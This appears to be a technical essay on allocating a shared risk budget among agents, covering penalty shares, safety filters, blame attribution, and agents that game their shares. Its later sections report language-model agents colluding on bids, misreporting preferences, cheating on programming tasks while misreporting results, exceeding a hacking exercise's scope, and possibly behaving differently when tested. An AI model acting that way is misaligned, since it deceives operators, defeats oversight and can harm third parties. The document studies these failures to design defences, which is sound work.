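LiRA had the highest average welfare in every task, but the reasons differ. The inventory task had two limits on rejected orders. LiRA exceeded one of them by nearly 5% and equal shares exceeded it by nearly 6%, so LiRA reduced the worse violation but didn't eliminate it. In harvesting, the team used little more than half of its budget. A limit with that much slack has a multiplier of zero at equilibrium, so the shares should make no difference, and LiRA's gain there isn't an example of the theorem. In driving, only LiRA kept its average incident rate within the limit, but its welfare lead over separate multipliers was small compared with the variation between training runs.

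Separate multipliers made no difference in the building task. All three started at the same value and received the same district-wide cost, so they stayed equal.

In the building task, three buildings control their cooling and earn a reward for comfort, while a shared limit applies to the district's excess demand on the grid. The learned shares of the penalty were 0.395, 0.387 and 0.218. In the one training run the paper examines in detail, buildings 1 and 2 tended to overcool and building 3 tended to be too warm. LiRA put more of the penalty on the two cold buildings, which then cooled less.

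| Building | Share | Change in electricity use | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.395 | −37.6 kWh | +4,430 |
| 2 | 0.387 | −32.7 kWh | +480 |
| 3 | 0.218 | −18.9 kWh | −30 |

The division is sensible, but it may not be evidence of adaptation with little loss of reward in the usual sense. An overcooled building becomes more comfortable when it cools less, so a well-trained agent should cool less even without a penalty. Each building's reward depends on its own temperature and the three rewards count equally, so the theory gives no reason to expect unequal shares to help once training has finished. It seems more likely that the penalty made up for incomplete training. The run was also unusually good. Its welfare gain was about 4,880, while the average over the three runs was 2,360.

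The result is fragile as well. Cao and colleagues changed one setting at a time, using the same three training seeds:

| Setting | Welfare | Excess demand (budget 28.76 kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting: 2 updates, 8 copies, step size 0.05 | −14,510 | 28.73 |
| 3 updates | −18,130 | 29.34 |
| 4 updates | −19,030 | 31.52 |
| 4 copies | −16,020 | 28.91 |
| 12 copies | −16,680 | 29.12 |
| Step size 0.025 | −20,670 | 32.97 |
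| Step size 0.1 | −15,780 | 32.75 |

Every neighbouring setting exceeded the budget on average, and three of the six had lower welfare than equal shares. Using 12 copies instead of 8 should make the estimate more accurate, but the result was worse, which suggests much of the difference is noise. The headline figure is the best of seven settings on the same three seeds, so it probably overstates what an operator would get on a new problem. Even in the main setting, the runs varied so much that at least one of the three must have exceeded the budget.

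LiRA's shares also stay the same in every situation. In the corridor, a fixed share works if robot B is always the empty one, but if the robots take turns carrying urgent packages, the penalty falls on the wrong robot about half the time. SafeDiSTL's influence weights change at every step but don't account for the package. A method that combined the two would need to estimate, in each state, both influence and how much each agent would lose by adapting. Cao and colleagues note that learning shares for each state is considerably harder.

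### Who gives way in a safety filter?

A safety filter adjusts each agent's planned action as the agents move, changing it just enough to keep the team safe. Most filters use a control barrier function $b$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe region. The filter leaves the planned actions unchanged as long as $b$ doesn't fall too fast for its current value.

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from what it wants to do. If agent $i$ wants action $u_i^{\text{des}}$, the filter chooses the actions that

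$$\text{minimise } \sum_i \gamma_i \,\|u_i - u_i^{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot b + \alpha(b) \ge 0 ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast $b$ may fall. (The full version has two more terms, which keep the answer unique and allow small violations when nothing else is possible.) A smaller $\gamma_i$ makes it cheaper to change agent $i$'s action, so that agent has more responsibility.

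For example, suppose two robots are 2 metres apart, drive towards each other at 1 metre per second each, and must stay at least 1 metre apart. With $b = (\text{distance})^2 - 1$ and $\alpha(b) = b$, the filter lets the gap close at no more than 0.75 metres per second, so the robots must reduce their combined speed by 1.25 metres per second. With $\gamma_1 = 0.8$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.2$, robot 1 slows by 0.25 and robot 2 slows by 1, which stops it. The safety condition would also hold if robot 1 stopped and robot 2 slowed by 0.25.

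Remy and colleagues use the filter in reverse to work out how people share responsibility, by finding the values of $\gamma$ that best reproduce recorded behaviour. Their data came from pairs of drivers in a simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. When a faster car came from behind, the model learned that the slower driver usually gave way. When the cars started level and at the same speed, either might go first. The model could not represent both patterns, so it made the drivers equally responsible everywhere. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) address this in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* by learning a probability distribution over possible splits, which they test on recordings of real traffic.

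The estimates depend on knowing what each driver wanted, which the researchers in the lane-swapping study described with a formula they wrote by hand. If a driver slowed down for a reason the formula left out, the model would treat it as consideration for the other car. The method also describes how people behave, which isn't necessarily how a fleet should behave. If a fleet copied drivers who give way to faster cars, its agents would have a reason to speed up.

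Other filters choose the split by how much it disrupts the agents' plans or whether it is feasible. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) assigns responsibility for avoiding each collision so as to minimise an upper bound on how far the agents must deviate from their plans to stay safe. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025), agents divide these responsibilities among themselves by auction, so each has fewer constraints to enforce.

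An agent that would lose little by giving way may still be unable to. For example, three robots might be in a row, with each gap having to widen at 1 metre per second. If each pair splits its duty equally, the middle robot must move right at 0.5 metres per second to widen the gap on its left, and left at the same speed to widen the gap on its right. It can't do both, but this conflict doesn't arise if the outer robots take on the whole duty.

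In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) solve this by giving each agent the part of each constraint that it has room to meet. They prove that any split is safe as long as each constraint's shares add up to one and every agent meets its own share. As with risk shares, the planner is then free to choose the split on other grounds. It chooses the split that maximises the smallest safety margin left to any agent. If each agent's possible actions form a polytope (a region with flat sides), this is a linear program that the planner can solve at every control step.

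In simulations of 6 to 12 vehicles with unequal engines, equal shares left at least one vehicle with no acceptable action in 51% of control steps. The new split reduced this to 6.2%, close to the 5.6% for a filter that controlled all the vehicles centrally. The number of unsafe runs fell from 118 out of 160 to 24, which is still 15%. A simpler rule that gave stronger vehicles more of the duty had 121 unsafe runs, about as many as equal shares. The new split also has a practical limitation, because its planner needs the position and speed of every vehicle.

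### Blame for the past and risk for the future

Operators may also want to divide blame after something has gone wrong. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this by imagining that the agents correct their behaviour one at a time. It considers every possible order and charges each agent the average improvement that its correction brings. If $v(S)$ is the most that the group $S$ could have improved the result while everyone else behaved as before, agent $i$'s blame is

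$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

Suppose the two corridor robots both drove on and crashed, and the team lost 20 points. If only A had waited, the team would have lost 10 points, an improvement of 10. If only B had waited, the team would have lost 4, an improvement of 16. The largest improvement they could have achieved together is also 16.

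| Order of correction | A's improvement | B's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 6 |
| B, then A | 0 | 16 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 11 |

B takes 69% of the blame, although A had four times as much influence on the clearance. The two robots' shares add up to 16, the whole avoidable loss. Penalizing each robot for the loss it could have avoided alone would give 10 and 16, a total of 26, which is more than the team could have saved.

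The Shapley value can penalise good behaviour. Suppose a supervisor can override a driver, and the team earns these amounts:

| | Supervisor trusts the driver | Supervisor overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Careful driver | 10 | 4 |
| Careless driver | 0 | 4 |

Suppose a supervisor can either trust or override a careless driver. If the supervisor trusts the driver, the team earns nothing, and the Shapley value assigns 8 points of blame to the driver and 2 to the supervisor. If the supervisor overrides, which is the best available choice, the team earns 4, but the supervisor's blame rises to 3 because, if the driver had been careful, overriding would have wasted the driver's work.

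Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found the same problem in a simulation with one agent that could override another. They prove that no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- the blame adds up to the whole avoidable loss;
- agents that contribute equally get equal blame;
- an agent that contributes nothing gets none;
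- an agent never gets more blame for a policy that makes the team do at least as well.

One proposed rule weakens the first and last conditions, so some of the loss goes unassigned. That may be acceptable in an accident report, but in training it would weaken the penalty unless the designer scaled the penalty back up. The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation, because ten agents form 1,023 groups and the designer must find the best policy for each one.

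Euler allocation, which banks use to divide risk capital among their businesses, is forward-looking instead. A business's contribution is the rate at which total risk would grow if that business became slightly larger. Tasche (2007) explains in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* that these contributions add up to the total if the risk measure is smooth and doubles when every business doubles in size. Gautier and colleagues' method for sharing resources, which charges each agent its average use in the team's worst cases, follows the same principle.

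Suppose the results of two agents are independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 4. The standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and the Euler contributions are $3^2/5 = 1.8$ and $4^2/5 = 3.2$, which sum to 5. If the operator instead measured how much the risk would fall without each agent, it would assign 1 to the first and 2 to the second, leaving 2 of the 5 unallocated.

The operator can also use the contributions to decide which agent should do more. If agent 1 earns 2 and agent 2 earns 3, they earn 1.11 and 0.94 per unit of risk contributed, while the team earns 1.00 per unit of risk. Expanding agent 1 slightly would therefore increase the team's earnings per unit of risk. Dividing each agent's earnings by its own standard deviation would give 0.67 and 0.75, and the operator would wrongly choose agent 2.

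An agent's contribution may be negative when agents offset each other's risks, as *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) notes for banks. If the two agents had a correlation of −0.9, agent 1's contribution would be about −1.0 and agent 2's about 2.8. A negative contribution makes sense as a credit for reducing total risk, but not as an aircraft's probability of crashing, which can't be below zero.

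More fundamentally, Euler allocation cannot divide a probability of failure. Doubling every agent's gains and losses does not change the chance that the team makes a loss, so the agents' Euler contributions to that chance add up to zero and cannot serve as risk shares.

An operator should keep penalties for past violations separate from permission to take future risk. A responsibility share sets how strongly an agent learns from a violation. Unlike a risk share $\delta_i$, it doesn't cap the risk that the agent may run, so an agent with 20% of the penalty may go on to cause most of the violations.

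Blame for an accident is also a poor reason to change a risk share. The firefighting tanker received 99% of the pair's budget because it gained most from flying low. If it crashes, a replacement tanker will gain just as much, so the best division for the next mission is the same. The estimate of the risk may need to change, though. Suppose the operator had thought there was a 90% chance that the tanker's flight carried a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance that it carried a 1% risk. After one crash, the chance that the risk is 1% rises to about 53%. The replacement should then fly higher to stay within the same share.

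## What happens when agents game their share?

Planners and markets divide a joint risk budget using what the agents report about themselves. Agents that have different owners, or that each learn from their own reward, may gain by lying. A lie about how much risk an agent needs only sends the budget to the wrong agents, but a lie about how much risk it runs can take the team over $\Delta$. A planner's honest mistakes about these quantities have the same effects.

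### Claiming to need more

In the simplified firefighting example, the cost of flying high has a weight of 100 for the tanker and 1 for the observer. If the observer also claims a weight of 100, the planner treats the two aircraft as identical and gives each half of the 0.1% risk budget. The observer can then fly at 3.29 standard deviations instead of 4.33, so it gains about 1.0, but the tanker has to fly higher and the team's true cost rises by about 18.8. If the observer claims 10,000 instead, the aircraft swap their original shares. The observer gains only another 0.2, while the team's loss grows to about 123.

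In MIRA, the risk market from Ono and Williams, agents report how much risk they want at each price instead of reporting weights. The observer can still get the same result by reporting the demand a tanker would. No money changes hands, so lying costs the observer nothing.

People who compete for a shared resource exaggerate in the same way. *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad* (Wessen and Porter, 2013) describes what happens when one NASA manager hands out mass, power and money on a spacecraft. Teams expect to get less than they ask for, so they ask for more than they need. The manager has limited information and tends to cut everyone equally. Unhappy teams can appeal, which takes little more than preparing a few slides.

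Austin-Breneman, Yu and Yang (2015), in *Biased Information Passing Between Subsystems Over Time in Complex System Design*, interviewed twelve engineers at a large aerospace organisation and found the same habit of padding estimates. One said mass estimates started with a 30% cushion, which shrank to 10% near the final design review. Another had padded a budget by 30% with tests the team could drop later. Most of the subsystem designers independently spoke of keeping something "in my back pocket". These cushions were in addition to the ordinary safety margins for uncertainty.

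Padding spreads because once some agents pad their requests, honest agents get less than they need. Suppose ten agents each need 0.1% of risk, the budget is 1%, and the coordinator scales all requests down to fit. If nine agents ask for 0.13%, the honest one gets 0.079%. If all ten ask for 0.13%, each gets 0.1%, the same as if all had been honest, but the coordinator can no longer tell from the requests which agents need more. Granting every agent's minimum first, which otherwise works better than scaling alone, gives agents a reason to exaggerate their minimums.

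Austin-Breneman and colleagues also simulated two design teams that took turns optimising their own part and passing their numbers on. Padding those numbers by a constant 30% led to a worse final design in most of the 15 test problems. Padding that shrank each round led to designs as good as those from honest numbers, but usually took more rounds. In one problem, nearly all the damage came from one team's padding. The simulations used standard mathematical test problems, so they don't show how much padding harms a real project. The interviews covered a single organisation.

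### Making agents pay

The observer would have a reason not to exaggerate its weight if it had to pay for its risk with something it valued, such as money or, for a learning agent, the reward it trains on. Claiming a weight of 100 raises the market price from about 29,900 to about 56,300. At that price, its half of the budget costs 28.1, far more than the 1.0 it gains from flying lower.

However, charging the market price gives the tanker a reason to instead understate how much it wants. It buys almost the whole budget, so it can push the price down by doing so.

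| Weight the tanker claims | Its cost from height | Its payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (true) | 309.2 | 29.7 | 338.9 |
| 50 | 309.5 | 14.8 | 324.3 |
| 10 | 311.4 | 3.0 | 314.4 |
| 5 | 313.8 | 1.5 | 315.3 |

The tanker saves nearly 27 in payments by claiming a weight of about 10, and it flies only slightly higher. The lie raises the team's true cost by only 1.6 here, but an operator who used the resulting price to estimate the value of a larger budget would get a wrong estimate.

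A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment removes both temptations. Each agent pays for the harm that its presence does to the others:

$$t_i = \sum_{j \ne i} J_j(\delta_j) \;-\; \min_{\sum_{j\ne i}\delta'_j \le \Delta}\; \sum_{j \ne i} J_j(\delta'_j) .$$

The first sum is the other agents' total cost with agent $i$ in the team, and the second is what their total cost would be if they had the whole budget to themselves. Agent $i$ cannot affect the second sum, so its own cost plus its payment equals the team's total cost minus a constant. It therefore does best when the planner minimises the true total, which requires agent $i$ to report truthfully.

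Without the observer, the tanker could fly at 3.09 and its cost would be 309.0. If the observer claims a weight of 100, the tanker's cost rises to 329.1, so the observer pays 20.0 instead of the 0.2 it would pay if honest. The lie raises its payment by 19.8 and gains it 1.0, a net loss of 18.8, which equals the team's loss. An honest tanker pays 1.2, and understating its weight as 10 would leave it 1.6 worse off.

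VCG payments take more computation than a single price because the planner has to solve the problem once with every agent and once more with each agent left out in turn, or nine times for a team of eight. The operator also has to keep the money or return it in a way that no agent can influence with its own report. Otherwise, agents may again gain by lying.

In a repeated market, an agent might accept a loss now to get a lower price later. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) studies a planner that hands out one item at a time under a long-run limit. The planner gives each item to the agent with the highest value after a charge for what that agent consumes. The paper proves that a suitable payment makes honesty best for agents that think only about the current round. Suppose the planner charges 1 minute per 0.01% of risk. Drone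 A's shortcut saves 10 minutes and uses 0.06%, so it is worth 4 minutes after the charge. Drone B's saves 12 minutes and uses 0.1%, so it is worth 2. A wins, and pays its own charge of 6 minutes plus the 2 that B would have gained. The time saving A reports affects whether it wins, but not the payment of 8 minutes. The planner also keeps the consumption charge fixed for a block of rounds, so a lie in one round cannot change the charge in the next round of that block.

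The proof treats each agent's consumption as public. Similarly, the VCG calculation for the two aircraft assumes that the planner knows how large each aircraft's height errors are. Both methods stop agents from lying about what they want, but agents can still lie about how dangerous they are.

### How much can strategic bidding cost?

An operator may not need honest agents if the harm from strategic ones is limited. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, prove such a limit for a rule that divides a network link's fixed capacity among users in proportion to the payments they offer. This rule maximizes total utility when users take the price as given. When users anticipate how their own payments move the price, they still get at least three quarters of that maximum. The bound also holds for a network in which users bid separately for each link.

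In the worst case, one large user gains 1 per unit of capacity, and a crowd of tiny users gains ½ per unit. With one unit of capacity, the highest possible total gain is 1, reached when the large user gets all of it. But buying more raises the price the large user pays for all its capacity, so it stops at half. The crowd takes the rest, and the total gain is ½ + ¼ = ¾.

Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, a sequel with the same main title, find that the loss can reach about 34% when supply can grow at a cost. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, find that it is at most a third under a different pricing rule. A joint risk budget is fixed, so the 25% result is the closest match.

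If the firefighting pair bid for risk under the proportional rule, with real payments, the tanker ends up with about 92% of the budget and the team's cost is 315.4. That is only 1.8 above the best possible cost and much better than equal shares. It would still be unwise to rely on the 25% bound for risk, for several reasons:

- The theorem measures utility from a starting point of zero capacity, where a user is no worse off than nothing. With Gaussian errors, an aircraft with no risk share would have to fly infinitely high, so there is no such starting point and a percentage of total utility has no clear meaning.
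- It assumes that every extra unit helps a little less than the one before. Drone B's short cut needs the whole 0.1%, so B gains nothing from 0.09%. Under the proportional rule, it can't take the short cut if anyone else bids even a penny.
- A network can measure how much capacity each user takes. Nobody can read an aircraft's risk off a meter, and the theorem says nothing about users who take more than they bought.

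### Claiming to be safer than you are

Suppose the tanker reports height errors 20% smaller than they really are. It receives about the same share as before and still plans to fly 3.09 standard deviations above the trees, but it calculates that margin from the understated errors. Its actual margin is 2.47 standard deviations, which raises its crash risk to about 0.67% per flight, or one crash in 150 flights instead of one in 1,000.

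The tanker gains about 62 from this lie, roughly sixty times what the observer gained by exaggerating its need. The observer's share barely changes, so it has no reason to complain. The team's recorded risk stays within its budget, but the real total is nearly seven times $\Delta$.

In 2012, the bank JPMorgan showed how a unit under pressure can gain room under its risk limit in this way. Its Chief Investment Office had a limit on value at risk, a loss that trading should exceed on only a small fraction of days. In January the office exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The bank raised the limits temporarily, and at the end of the month it adopted a new risk model for the office that cut the measured risk by about half. This ended the breach even though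 the positions had not shrunk, and the office then added to them. The positions lost at least $6.2 billion that year. In May the bank withdrew the model, which relied on manual data entry and contained calculation errors.

The bank had started work on the model before the breach, so some of the people involved may not have meant to deceive. But the office that was over its limit also supplied the model that brought it back under. An operator can avoid this by having someone else estimate each agent's risk, and by not changing the estimation method while an agent is over its share.

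An operator can catch an agent that understates its risk much faster and more safely by measuring its ordinary errors than by waiting for crashes. The tanker can fly at a safe height while the operator records how far it strays from its planned path. If the errors are Gaussian, a check of 100 flights catches the 20% lie about 93% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest aircraft. Over 100 real missions, the lying tanker would have a 49% chance of crashing. The check assumes that the agent behaves the same way when someone is measuring it, which is doubtful for language models that recognise tests.

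Fines can make up for rare checks. If the operator checks one aircraft in ten, the fine must exceed about 660, more than twice the cost of the whole mission, to outweigh a gain of 62 from lying. An agent that cannot pay such a fine, or doesn't expect to exist when the fine is due, may lie anyway.

The operator could also score each agent's stated risk against what happens. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An agent that cares only about this score does best by stating its true belief. In the paper, six agents built on three language models compete to have their content selected. Each has a reason to exaggerate its confidence, because a higher report can get its content selected, and the payments are meant to make the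 agents report honestly.

For rare failures, the Brier score gives agents very little incentive to report honestly. If the tanker's true risk is 0.67% and it states 0.1%, its expected score worsens by only about 0.00003. To outweigh a gain of 62, the operator would have to multiply the score by 1.9 million, so the tanker would be penalized 1.9 million units for one crash in a mission whose total cost is 314. A logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and would need a penalty of about 60,000 per crash. Small lies would still benefit the tanker under either score, because the gain is proportional to the size of the lie and the expected penalty to its square.

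### Pushing danger onto others

An agent can look safe by shifting its risk to another agent. Suppose agent A passes its results to agent B, and each agent's share allows a 0.1% failure rate. If A skipped a check to save time, its results would still be good enough to pass, so its own failure rate would stay at 0.1%. But small errors in those results would raise B's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the operator attributes each failure to the agent that fails first, B will be the one over its share, even though A caused the increase.

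*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) builds this incentive into an experiment on how language models fail to collaborate even when they lose nothing by helping. The agents need information that other agents hold. An agent can send a true value or a false one, and if the recipient submits a task containing a false value, only the recipient is penalised. All the agents are told to maximise the whole system's revenue, but none of them earns anything for sending information.

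The operator can find out which agent is responsible by rerunning B's task with carefully checked inputs. If B's failure rate falls back to 0.1%, A is responsible for the other 0.2%. This works for software, which is easy to rerun, but less well for an encounter between two drones in a gust of wind, which is hard to reproduce.

Agents can game responsibility shares in a similar way. In the corridor example, robot B should wait because it loses little by waiting, so a learned split puts most of the penalty on B. If B behaves as if each second of delay loses 10 points instead of 1, the method will estimate that B loses more than A by waiting. Robot A then waits, and the team loses 10 points instead of 4. Cao and colleagues' method learns from how copies of the agents respond to the penalty, so an agent that learned to respond slowly could end up with a smaller share of it.

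### Hoarding, and the Cassini market

An agent that finishes early or needs less risk than it received has little reason to report the surplus, because the planner would take it away and the agent might need it later.

Matson (2010), the project scientist for NASA's Cassini mission to Saturn, describes the same problem among the teams that built its instruments. In *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation*, he compares the traditional arrangement, in which a payload manager holds a central reserve, with the market that Cassini used. Under a manager, he says, teams are wise to hide unused resources. Teams that declare an emergency early get help, while teams that first try to manage with what they have may find the reserve empty when they ask.

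Cassini instead gave all of the reserve, about 15% of the payload's resources, to the instrument teams at the start. It worked like this:

1. Each team signed a contract that guaranteed its instrument a place on the spacecraft if it arrived on time and within its limits.
2. Each team received its part of the reserve as money by year, mass, power and data rate.
3. Teams posted offers electronically and traded with one another, sometimes in three-way or four-way deals that a broker arranged.
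4. Three managers could veto a trade. Otherwise it was final, with no appeal.

A team had no reason to hoard spare mass, because it would be worthless after launch. The team could also safely disclose its reserve, since nobody could take it. Wessen and Porter report that costs grew by less than 1% and the mass of the instruments fell by 7%. According to Matson, all 18 instruments flew.

*On System Engineering a Barter-Based Re-Allocation of Space System Key Development Resources*, a doctoral thesis, compares 26 sets of NASA instruments for which experts reallocated resources with the only two that used barter, those on Cassini and the Earth-observing satellite Terra. Costs grew by 74% on average in the expert group and fell by 1.6% in the barter group. Cassini's contracts and early expert reviews may also have helped, and two missions are too few to separate their effect from that of trading.

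*A proposal for including technical failure risk in market-based resource reallocation* (Guikema, 2007) suggests letting teams trade the risk of system failure as well as other resources. A scale can check a team's claim about mass before launch, but no such instrument exists for risk, so a market for unused risk rewards agents for claiming to be safer than they are. Trading would then replace false claims that waste risk with false claims that can push the team over its budget. Suppose two drones hold 0.05% each, and the first claims to need only 0.01% and sells the rest to the second. If the first goes on flying as before, it still runs a risk of 0.05%, the second now runs 0.09%, and the team's risk is 0.14% against a budget of 0.1%.

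Banning transfers prevents this sale but brings back the hoarding. Shares that expire at the end of each task are a reasonable compromise. An agent can keep its unused share until then, and the coordinator gets it back automatically.

### Becoming several agents

When a planner gives every agent an equal share, an owner can get more of the budget by registering more agents. With ten agents and a budget of 1%, each gets 0.1%. If one owner splits its agent into five, each of the fourteen agents gets 0.071%. That owner now has 0.36%, and each of the other agents has lost more than a quarter of its share.

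If every agent gets an equal share, one agent can get more by posing as several. This is easy for software, which can copy itself, and hard for aircraft. Giving equal shares to owners or tasks instead removes the gain, provided that an owner cannot pose as several. Charging for each unit of risk also removes most of the gain, because five copies together pay as much for 0.1% as one agent would.

### Agents that collude

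Payments deter an agent from misreporting its weight on its own, but two agents that cooperate can keep their shares and pay almost nothing for them. If the tanker claims a weight of 1 and the observer claims 0.01, the ratio is still 100 to 1, so the planner divides the risk exactly as before. Their total VCG payments fall from 1.5 to 0.015.

Language models can find this arrangement if someone points them towards it. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play the game that Johari and Tsitsiklis analysed. In the two-agent version, each agent values the whole resource at 2 and gets a share proportional to its bid. The agents ran in separate sessions and could not communicate.

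Agents instructed to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the selfish equilibrium, where each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. Other agents played ten rounds and were told in their prompt that if everyone lowers their bids by the same factor, each gets the same amount for less money. They were also told to signal with a low bid and punish opponents that took advantage. These agents cut their bids sharply. In one exchange, an agent bid 0.1 against 0.2 and earned 0.57. It reasoned that it should stay at 0.1 until the other agent matched it, because each would then earn 0.9.

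The prompt practically told the agents to collude, so the experiment does not show that they would do it on their own. With many rounds but no hint, they changed their bids only slowly. The experiment does show that agents can collude without a private channel if they can see each other's bids. When they could see only the total, larger groups did not reach the cooperative outcome. MIRA's coordinator announces only a price, which is safer, though in a team of two each agent can work out the other's demand from the total.

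Yao and colleagues also found that agents assumed their opponents had the same values as they did, and cooperated less when that assumption was wrong. A tanker and an observer might therefore find it harder to collude than two identical drones would. Yao and colleagues regard the low bids as a success because they raise the agents' total profit. For an operator with a fixed budget, low bids are mostly harmless, since equal cuts to the bids leave the shares unchanged. They become dangerous if only the price limits the team's risk, because then a lower price means more risk.

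*Colosseum* (2026) proposes a method for detecting collusion among language-model agents that share a goal but may use their message board to pursue another one. It describes the task as a set of choices, one for each agent, with a known score for every combination. An auditor can then calculate how far the group's choices fall short of the goal, and what would have happened if a suspected group had chosen differently. The method needs a score that the agents cannot influence. If two drones vouch for each other's false risk estimates, and the score uses those estimates, the auditor will find nothing wrong.

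### Do language models lie when lying doesn't pay?

Payments meant to encourage truthful reports assume that agents work out their own interest correctly. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested how language-model agents report their preferences under different rules for matching them with partners. The Boston mechanism favours agents that rank an option first, so an agent can often gain by listing an attainable option above its true favourite. The agents discovered this, and those that misreported often got better matches, sometimes at the expense of others. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, far fewer agents gained by lying, but some still lied. They may have misunderstood the rule or overthought it, but the experiment did not show which.

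A good payment rule may lower the reward for lying without making agents report honestly. An operator should therefore test the rule on the agents that will use it, and explain to them in plain terms why honesty is their best choice.

### Choosing remedies

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on each agent's errors | Understating risk, and pushing danger onto others if the operator can rerun the task | Overstating need, hoarding, splitting, collusion over payments |
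| Fines | Lies that a check has a fair chance of finding | Lies that leave no trace, and agents that cannot pay |
| VCG payments | Overstating need, and asking for risk only to hoard it | Understating risk, pushing danger onto others, collusion |
| Shares that agents cannot transfer | Selling risk that the seller still runs | Hoarding, overstating need, understating risk |
| Shares for each owner or task | Splitting | Owners that use several names |

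Checks for understated and displaced risk should come first, because only these can take the team over $\Delta$ when the shares add up correctly. VCG payments are worth using mainly when agents belong to different owners and differ widely in what they gain from risk. An operator that trains all the agents can get much the same effect without money by rewarding each agent for the team's result.

Fixed equal shares also defend against exaggeration, because an agent's share doesn't depend on how much it says it needs. With equal shares, the firefighting pair loses 18.8 compared with the best division. That is a large loss if the observer would have been honest, but it is no more than the team loses if the observer claims a weight of 100, and far less than the 123 it loses if the observer claims 10,000.

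## Can a risk budget be divided among language-model agents?

A planner for aircraft can turn a risk share into a safe height above the trees. An agent that answers customers or edits code has no such margin to set. To give it a share of a joint risk budget, an operator needs four things:

- a failure event that people can recognise when it happens;
- an estimate of how often each agent causes it;
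- behaviour that stays the same between the test and the job;
- a way to stop an agent that would exceed its share.

### What counts as a failure?

Sometimes a clear definition is possible. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. An investigator can apply that definition to a log. With only 43 runs, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The rate also applies only to that set-up, in which the model had internet access and lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

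Other failures are easy to miss. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes tests of whether Anthropic's models cheat on programming tasks. Graders marked only a few of Claude Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. These looked like grading errors at first, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. If graders miss half of an agent's failures, the operator needs twice as many test runs to show that the agent is within its share.

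### How many test runs?

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, independently each time. It gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below the share $\delta$, the operator needs enough clean runs that an agent at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

$$(1-\delta)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\delta)} \approx \frac{3}{\delta} .$$

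If 100 agents divide a budget of 1% equally, each has a share of 0.01% and needs about 30,000 clean runs. The whole team needs three million. In general, $N$ agents with equal shares need

$$N \cdot \frac{3}{\Delta/N} = \frac{3N^2}{\Delta}$$

runs, so doubling the team quadruples the testing. The operator could instead test the whole team together against the 1% limit, which takes about 300 clean runs whatever the size of the team.

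| Agents | Runs for each agent | Runs for all agents | Runs of the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 3 million | 300 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 300 million | 300 |

The team test also catches failures between agents, which solo tests miss. But it doesn't show which agents are within their shares, and Euler allocation can't divide a probability of failure among them afterwards. The operator must repeat the test whenever the team changes, and every run uses all 100 agents.

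A cheaper solo test is enough if the operator only wants to know that the agents' separate risks add up to at most 1%. Each agent does $m$ runs alone, and the chance that none of them ever fails is

$$\prod_i (1-p_i)^m \le e^{-m\sum_i p_i} .$$

With $m = 300$ and risks that add up to 1%, this is about 5%. So 300 clean runs per agent, or 30,000 in all, are enough to bound the sum. If the operator later replaces one agent, only the new agent needs another 300 runs. As with the team test, one agent could still account for the whole budget. Shares are easier to verify when the agents are identical and have identical jobs, because all their runs measure the same rate, so 30,000 runs in total would verify each agent's share.

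Testing is harder in practice for three reasons. First, each run has to last as long as the period the budget covers. If the 1% budget covers a month in which each agent does 1,000 tasks, an agent's risk per task must be below one in ten million, and showing that takes 30 million test tasks per agent. Second, the 95% confidence applies to each agent separately. Being 95% confident that all 100 agents are within their shares takes about 76,000 runs each. Third, agents whose risk is within their share often fail the test. An agent whose true risk is half its share has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its risk must be about 1/28 of its share.

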